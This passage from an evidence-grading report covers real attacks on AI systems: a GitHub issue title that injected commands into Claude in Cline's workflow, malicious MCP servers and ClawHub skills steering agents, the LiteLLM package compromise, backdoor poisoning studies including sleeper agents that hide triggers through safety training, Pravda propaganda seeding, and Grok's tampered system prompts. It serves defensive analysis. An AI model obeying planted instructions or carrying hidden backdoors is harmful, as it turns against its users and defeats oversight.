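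This evidence is circumstantial. Khan calls the sorting job "the most obvious path" but leaves open whether the attacker took it, and Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't confirm that this one did it. Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, is more confident. The injected title is still the most likely explanation, because signs of cache tampering appeared within days of it and the nightly job held the key that someone later used.

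### What the Cline release did

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can have wide access to the computer it runs on. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the headline's 4,000, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads are automatic.

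Rizwan says that the attacker took no user data and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that he also considered the impact low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's gateway, the background program that controls the agent.

It mattered more than Rizwan's assurance suggests that the gateway wasn't running. Later in February, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw that let a malicious web page guess the gateway's password and take over the agent, as reported in the news digest *AI创业新闻* (2026). OpenClaw's developers fixed it within a day, but Cline's users had already received the program and avoided this risk only because the gateway was off. Microsoft's security researchers have advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer at all.

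The attacker could also have done much more harm, because the nightly job had access to the keys for publishing the editor extension, which had millions of installations. Cline didn't replace those keys until 9 February. Bargury thinks the release was a demonstration by a bug hunter, because the same account had just tested a project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunting. The Hacker News considered both the culprit and the aim unclear.

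Cline confirms that an outsider used its key to put unwanted software on users' computers. The harm was minor. Outside researchers examined the release but haven't identified anyone it affected, so the case is grade 4.

This particular way in existed only because of the AI. Claude was set up to read what strangers wrote, and Rizwan concedes that giving it command access was equivalent to giving every GitHub user the same access. The rest of the attack used known techniques. A title can also let attackers in without any AI, as Nx's faulty script shows, but programmers can fix such a script completely. Cline had no equivalent fix for Claude, so it removed the job and plans to keep any future version from running commands.

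### Malicious add-ons

Attackers can also avoid having to break in by offering an add-on that people install themselves. Many add-ons are MCP servers, programs that give an agent new tools through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol. One MCP server, postmark-mcp, handled email. Kodathala, citing the company Beam AI, reports that it had 15 clean releases before a new one added code that sent users' email to an outsider.

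The attack worked without deceiving the model. The agent passed an email to the tool, as its user wanted, and the tool copied it to someone else. An ordinary email plug-in could have done the same, so the theft didn't depend on AI. The clean releases made the attack hard to catch, because a company that inspected the add-on before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Kodathala's brief account doesn't name any victims or give the number of installations, so it supports only grade 3.

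OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are mainly files of written instructions for the agent, and anyone can offer one on the ClawHub marketplace. The AI security company Straiker analysed 3,505 skills and found at least 71 malicious ones, or about 2%, according to *AI创业新闻*. Some posed as cryptocurrency tools and redirected payments to the attackers' wallets. The article doesn't explain how Straiker decided which skills were malicious, so other scans might well produce a different rate.

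The claim that criminals were using the marketplace has better support. The security company Trend Micro found a skill that led to Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi Security and OpenSourceMalware had already linked malicious ClawHub skills to a server that also appeared in Trend Micro's findings. VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, had labelled the skill harmless because it only told the agent to install a supposed requirement. The harmful command was on a separate website. OpenClaw would visit the site and read the instructions, but whether it carried them out depended on the model.

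The same malware, Atomic Stealer, could also spread without the model's involvement. Someone left comments on the pages of legitimate skills, telling people to run a command if the skill didn't work on their Mac, and the command downloaded the malware. Because the comments targeted users directly, removing the AI would have stopped only the version of the attack that relied on fooling the agent.

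Another scheme depended more on AI. An account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posed as an agent and recommended its own skills to the others. One skill told agents to store the private keys to their cryptocurrency wallets unencrypted, buy a worthless coin and send all payments through the attacker's systems. The scheme targeted software that could read the recommendation and spend money without its owner's involvement, though a scammer could also try to talk people into the same purchases. The reports name nobody who lost money or data through any of these skills, so the ClawHub cases are grade 3.

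### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many AI companies. In March 2026, attackers got tampered versions of it onto PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Kodathala, again relying on Beam AI, reports about 47,000 downloads in the three hours the tampered versions were available. As with Cline, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. He names no victims, which supports grade 3.

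The LiteLLM attack targeted AI software, but ordinary malware did the stealing, and no model had to follow a planted instruction or search for files. LiteLLM may have been worth attacking because a program that uses several companies' models usually needs a key for each. The same malware would have worked in any other popular Python package. The case was therefore a supply-chain attack on AI developers, and it is poor evidence that an AI system can be turned against its users. The Nx attack is better evidence, even though Nx isn't an AI product, because the attackers got some assistants to search their own users' files.

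## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

The attackers in the Nx and LiteLLM cases tampered with software that programmers install. Someone who gets text into a model's training data could change the model itself, and therefore every product built on it. Researchers have done this in the laboratory with a few hundred documents. It is much less clear whether anyone has done it to a model the public uses. The best-known suspected case involves Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and researchers disagree about how much effect it has had.

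### How training plants a backdoor

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

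A backdoor consists of a trigger, usually a phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text, and a target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears. Suppose an attacker wants a shop's chatbot to grant a refund whenever a message contains the made-up word "quillomere". He publishes many documents in which a customer uses the word and the shop grants a refund. Each time the model is trained on one of them, a refund becomes slightly more likely to follow that word. After enough repetitions, the model has learned the connection in the same way it learned that Paris is the capital of France.

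A backdoored model behaves normally when the text doesn't contain the trigger. This makes the backdoor hard to find, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and their training sets grow. Their experiments on poisoned pretraining were the largest up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute.

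The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random points. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

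The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because it shows up during pretraining, while many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

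The researchers detected gibberish using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. They had every model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably garbled by then.

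The attack didn't work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked on all four model sizes with 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increases were closer together, ranging from about 355 to 460. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on in between.

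Experiments on existing models took less compute and gave similar results. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

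They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two ways of counting. Its last row is a hypothetical training set, much larger than any in the study.

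| Training set | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

If attackers need only about 250 documents, a larger training set doesn't make their work harder, and a developer who collects more of the web also gives them more places to plant text. Larger training sets would protect models if attackers had to poison 0.1% of the data, because hardly anyone could place six million documents unnoticed. Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoned documents can still work when mixed with more clean text because larger models learn from fewer examples. The attack probably also benefits from the fact that clean text almost never contains the trigger, and so doesn't teach the model to respond to it normally.

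The study cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is over 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial models, and nobody knows whether about 250 poisoned documents would be enough to backdoor those. The backdoor also only made the models write gibberish after a strange word, which is a nuisance at worst. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more dangerous behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The fine-tuning experiments did plant a dangerous behaviour, but that attack requires access to the examples a developer has selected, which is much harder than publishing a web page.

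Most importantly, the team didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and it says it hasn't demonstrated a complete attack. The study is grade 1. The GPT-3.5 experiment used a commercial model but changed only the researchers' own copy.

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting a developer to collect the planted pages at all, rather than producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was collected could simply make it longer. Anthropic adds that defenders have an advantage because they act second and can inspect both the data and the finished model. This is a fair point, but inspection works only if defenders know what to look for.

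Press reports have overstated the finding. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article about Russian propaganda, presents 250 documents as enough to get a piece of information into a model of any size. The experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a rare trigger. Training data contains a great deal of accurate text about the war in Ukraine, and the study didn't measure how many documents it would take to make a model repeat a false claim despite that text.

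### Whether a backdoor survives, and who could find it

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, reports the best-known test of whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful goal, and then applied the usual safety methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the backdoors persisted through training on examples of good answers, training that rewards answers people prefer, and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

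This was also a laboratory result, at grade 1, and it doesn't show whether backdoors inserted during pretraining survive fine-tuning. Neither does the 250-document study. Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining, while Souly and colleagues inserted theirs during pretraining but didn't test whether they survived fine-tuning. Another 2024 study did both, and the backdoors that made its models output gibberish survived, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

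In 2025, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, then kept training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

Researchers tested backdoored models with phrases similar but not identical to the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. This makes backdoors hard to detect by testing, because a tester could come close to the right phrase and see nothing wrong.

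Searching the training data for suspicious documents can miss a backdoor. Bouaziz and colleagues showed in *Winter Soldier* (2025) that a model can learn a planted response to a prompt even if neither appears in the training data, so a filter that looks for the trigger next to the bad behaviour wouldn't catch it.

### Model files that carry malware

Instead of waiting for a developer to collect their text, attackers can upload a compromised model to Hugging Face, where many people download finished models. Such a file can be dangerous in two different ways.

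Some model files can contain commands as well as numbers. One example is pickle, a common format for saving data in the programming language Python. A program that loads a pickle file may run any commands in it. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the computer, while the model in the file still works. Security firms have found malicious model files like this on Hugging Face. They belong with tampered software packages, because the damage comes from ordinary malware rather than from the model. A harmful file that the public could download is grade 3 until somebody confirms a victim. Scanners can look for the commands, and newer formats that store only numbers avoid the problem.

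In the other kind of file, the attacker has changed the model's weights. The file contains no suspicious commands and loads safely, but the model behaves differently when the trigger appears. Switching to a safer file format doesn't help, because the altered weights remain.

People who make claims about "malicious models" often don't specify whether someone changed the model's weights or its instructions, and the evidence for the two is very unequal. Souly and colleagues describe many backdoors that researchers planted in models they controlled, but no attack on a model in public use. The box on attacks against AI systems in the *International AI Safety Report* names no victim either. An unauthorised edit to a chatbot's instructions, as in Grok's case, can change what millions of people read, but it does not change the model's weights.

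### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru, is the case most often cited as real poisoning. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. The network started in April 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, putting out about 3.6 million articles a year in dozens of languages.

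Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had 23 followers on average. This led the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, to propose that the intended readers are machines, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. NewsGuard went further and said it had confirmed that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots.

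The evidence of intent is indirect but has grown. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But he was describing his own methods, and NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the network.

Leaked documents reveal similar plans at the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, describes a proposal for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents show that the firm wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. It is a different company from the one behind Pravda.

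### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test run on 22 April 2025, the month after NewsGuard published. In that test, only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

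| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims, each asked in three ways) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | repeating the claim, even with a warning | confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that cited Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The last row shows that the two audits found Pravda links at fairly similar rates, so their results differ mainly in how often chatbots endorsed a false claim. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the audits' questions and scoring.

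Only a third of NewsGuard's questions were neutral. Another third assumed the claim was true, and the rest tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story as fact. The academics asked whether he had banned it, and that question produced no references to Pravda, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

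Different scoring rules widened the gap between the two studies' results. NewsGuard failed a chatbot that repeated a claim even if it also urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. Each rule has some merit. Readers can easily miss a warning at the end of a long answer, but an answer that calls a story unverified still tells them something useful.

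The academic figure is based on 416 answers to just 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times, so a few different questions could have changed the result considerably. The researchers call their study preliminary. They also tested the chatbots after NewsGuard published its findings, so companies may already have blocked some of the sites, and new articles may have debunked some of the claims.

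Still, 5% is the better estimate for ordinary users asking straightforward questions, because NewsGuard's 33% includes answers to people who were trying to get falsehoods.

### Gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic has to use whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the answers to their questions about widely debunked claims cited Pravda. They argue that if the network had changed the models' answers about the world, its sites would have appeared in response to all kinds of questions.

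This is a good argument against the claim that Pravda has biased chatbots in general, but a weaker one against the claim that the network benefits from data voids. Anyone who invents an event also creates a void, because newspapers don't report on a battle that never took place, at least until the rumour is big enough to debunk. The academics reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every sort. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids without aiming at them. Lawfare takes a middle position, in which some failures are side effects of widespread rumours and others result from deliberate seeding.

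### Training data or live search

An article from the Pravda network can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The developer may have included it in the training data, or the chatbot may find it by searching the web after the user asks a question. NewsGuard mixes the two in its report. It first accuses the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, and later warns about their training data being saturated.

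One chatbot in the audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. No developer trains and releases a model that quickly, so the chatbot must have found the article through web search. A system that repeats a planted article it has just read resembles a hijacked one, although the article contains only false claims, not hidden instructions. The developer can block the site the next day. Material that has shaped the model's weights is much harder to remove, but neither audit shows that Pravda's articles have affected any model's weights.

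Better evidence about training data comes from China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from these media, which suggests that their training data included this material.

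To test the effect, the team gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, additional training on state media. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. In commercial models, human judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. The commercial results are correlations, and the Llama 2 experiment concentrated the documents at the end of training, so the same number of pages scattered across the web may not have the same effect.

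The study shows that a government can influence models through their training data without attacking anyone. Chinese state media exist mainly to influence people, and developers collected the text themselves. The models weren't compromised in the usual sense, but the finding makes the long-term worry about Pravda more plausible. The controlled experiment is grade 1. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on his website, solomonmg, that newer models complete the state-media phrases substantially more often.

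### The audits of 2026

Failure rates vary widely across the newer audits, and the choice of questions again explains much of the difference. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test in which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six popular chatbots. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

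NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which the 2025 audits hadn't done. Chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a failure rate whether chatbots have made people's information worse.

Demos, a British think tank, audited 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. Another 31% used its claims without citing the source, and 52% directly refuted them.

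Results also vary by language. 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome tested six models with seven questions in each of three languages. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers (two of the seven) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, did so in 86% of its Russian answers. Alice once wrote an accurate answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. Poisoned data wouldn't explain that replacement, which looks like the result of a control on the finished product.

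An audit that deliberately targeted data voids also found high failure rates, this time in Western models. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. The organisation asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims found on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Each model repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers.

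Some answers repeated a claim without endorsing it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%, or about 34% of all Mistral's answers and 20% of Claude's. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

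These figures support Alyukov and colleagues' view that chatbots do worst where reliable coverage is missing. They also show that the problem persists after researchers identify it as a data void. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample was too small to show a difference. NewsGuard had predicted in 2025 that blocking Pravda wouldn't be enough, because the same claims are available from the sources it copies.

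Researchers asked the questions in all these tests, and there is much less evidence about real users. Volný reports that the German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and found that chatbots named Pravda as a source in only 2 of NDR's 30 queries. 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* cites web traffic figures showing that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites in the last three months of 2025. Claude accounted for almost 10% of the click-throughs to News Pravda, but this may not be many people, because NewsGuard found few visitors to the network's sites.

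The traffic figures show that real people followed these links, but they don't measure what those people believed afterwards. The Pravda network is therefore grade 3 as an attempt to manipulate chatbots. None of these audits confirms the narrower claim that the network has changed a commercial model's weights.

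## Grok's altered instructions

Tampering with a public chatbot's instructions is much better documented than tampering with its weights. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions about baseball and television with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation. The company had given a similar explanation for another change in February.

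### The replies of 14 May

People on X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag Grok in a post, often to settle an argument, and it replies publicly. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about South Africa, as Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. It did the same after explaining a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok began its reply by discussing "white genocide", according to Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025).

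The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, in this case South Africa's white farmers. Nolan and Smith cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often promoted the theory. That same week, the Trump administration had brought a group of white South Africans to the US as refugees.

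Most of the replies that reporters quoted did not endorse the theory. In the HBO reply, Grok noted that courts and experts blamed ordinary crime, then claimed to be sceptical of both sides. The reply still presented a baseless claim as an open question to someone who hadn't asked about it.

The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It posted a statement late on Thursday 15 May, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. xAI said that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic", and that this violated company policies. The company said it would publish Grok's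 system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because whoever made this change had got around the existing review. A team would be on duty day and night to deal with bad answers that xAI's automated systems missed.

### What the instruction probably said

xAI's statement didn't include the text of the instruction. The best-known version comes from Grok itself, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an article by a forecasting group, quotes it. In this version, the prompt told Grok to accept white genocide as real and to reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". It also told Grok to acknowledge that the issue was complex.

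Chatbots often make up explanations for their own behaviour, so this would be weak evidence by itself. But the text would explain both the changes of subject and the hedging in Grok's replies. Thompson (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* that Grok also mentioned such an instruction during the episode, in a reply about whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. In February, Grok had quoted a hidden instruction that xAI then confirmed.

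Grok's account of who was responsible deserves much less trust. It told one user that "some rogue employee" had changed its prompt, but xAI's statement doesn't contain that phrase. xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review does suggest that an employee was responsible, but the company gave no name or motive. The only evidence outsiders have that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. Musk's views on South Africa made people suspicious of him, but they aren't evidence that he ordered the change.

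The instruction may have come from outside the system prompt. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* reports that a user on X speculated it came from a "Post Analysis", text that another part of the software adds to the model's input. The model could have followed the instruction in either place, but publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal text added elsewhere. xAI said only that the change was to the bot's "prompt", which could mean either.

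### Why the system prompt is the easiest thing to change

An edit to the system prompt affects the model's next reply to every user without any retraining, and it can be removed just as quickly.

Other ways of changing a model take much more work. The training that teaches a model its values often takes weeks or months, according to the AI Futures Project. Platformer compares the Grok edit to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To make it, Anthropic had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and amplify them. Someone who poisons training data has to wait for the developer to train a model on that data and release it. Editing the prompt avoids all of this but requires access to the company's systems, so it is easier for employees than for outsiders.

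A prompt edit is also hard for users to notice. The company should have a record of who changed the file, but the chatbot looks the same to users, and each user sees only a few of its answers. The May edit was easy to spot because it affected answers on every subject. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied* (2025) reports that Golbeck also noticed the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers normally vary a great deal. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response.

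If the instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, the answers would have been relevant, and an individual user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Researchers could still have found the change by comparing answers to the same questions from before and after it, but only if they had already recorded the earlier answers.

### The February instruction about Musk and Trump

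In February 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions it was following. Euronews (2025) describes an archived copy of the answer, in which the instructions included one to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok still named Musk as "a notable contender", so the instruction hadn't fully worked.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said a former OpenAI employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI removed the instruction after users complained. Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). When Euronews's fact-checkers later asked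 Grok the same question, it named Musk without qualification.

If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner. Babuschkin blamed a new employee, but a review process should have stopped the edit whoever made it. Less than three months later, someone got around the review process that xAI said it had.

### The antisemitic posts of July

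The posts in July did more obvious harm, but xAI didn't attribute them to an unauthorised change. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company updated its published instructions over the 4 July weekend and told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

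On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI paused the bot's replies that evening.

xAI apologised late that Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines had led Grok to join in when a thread contained hate speech. It blamed one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another that told it to reflect the tone of a post, and a third that told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

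This explains what triggered Grok's posts, but probably not why they were so extreme. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Willison had suspected the system prompt before xAI gave its explanation. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, objected that a small change to a system prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online text in such models' training data. If Bicking and Hall are right, removing the three lines fixed only part of the problem.

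### Why authorisation matters, and why it isn't enough

If xAI's account is true, Grok was an altered system in May because someone changed its instructions without authority. It was also an altered system in February, although the employee who changed the instructions then seems to have had permission to edit the file but didn't ask for approval. xAI deployed the July update itself and didn't intend the result. Nobody had compromised Grok, so that case is better described as a defective product.

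A company can prevent unauthorised edits by controlling who can change the system prompt, but that doesn't protect users from changes the company wants to make, which can last much longer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tested Grok on 41 political questions, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some of the updates followed complaints from Musk. The mixed results suggest that a system prompt is a crude way to give a model a consistent ideology. But these edits affected answers to ordinary political questions, where users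 were much less likely to notice them than a paragraph about South Africa in reply to a question about HBO.

The May case is grade 5, because Golbeck and many other users saw the replies and xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. The harm was small. Users got political claims they hadn't asked for, and nobody has shown that these changed anyone's mind. The narrower claim that the change was unauthorised is grade 4, because it relies on xAI's own account. The February case is also grade 4, since outsiders' only evidence was Grok's own output until Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. The July harm is grade 5, because the posts were public and xAI apologised for them, but it doesn't count as evidence of compromise.

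In May, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, but xAI didn't make clear whether that month's unauthorised change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing the full text for several products, including the bot on X. The institute is a non-profit that works on AI risk. A third-party listing, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, suggests that the collection was still online about a year after xAI created it, but not that it was up to date.

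The published prompts have been incomplete at least once, around the time of the July posts. Willison looked at them after the posts and guessed that the lines about media bias and political incorrectness were to blame. xAI blamed different lines, and Willison found that one of them, about offending people who are politically correct, had never appeared in the published versions. He described xAI's process for updating the collection as manual and called for an automatic one. Without it, readers can't be sure that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

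Publishing the prompt worked better a few days later. Users had found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and published the edit. But if xAI's explanation is right, the old prompt contained no instruction to search for Musk's opinions, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

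xAI was still publishing some prompts in July 2026, when it released the code for its coding agent, Grok Build. One of the prompts in that code told the model not to reveal it, as Willison (2026) noticed.

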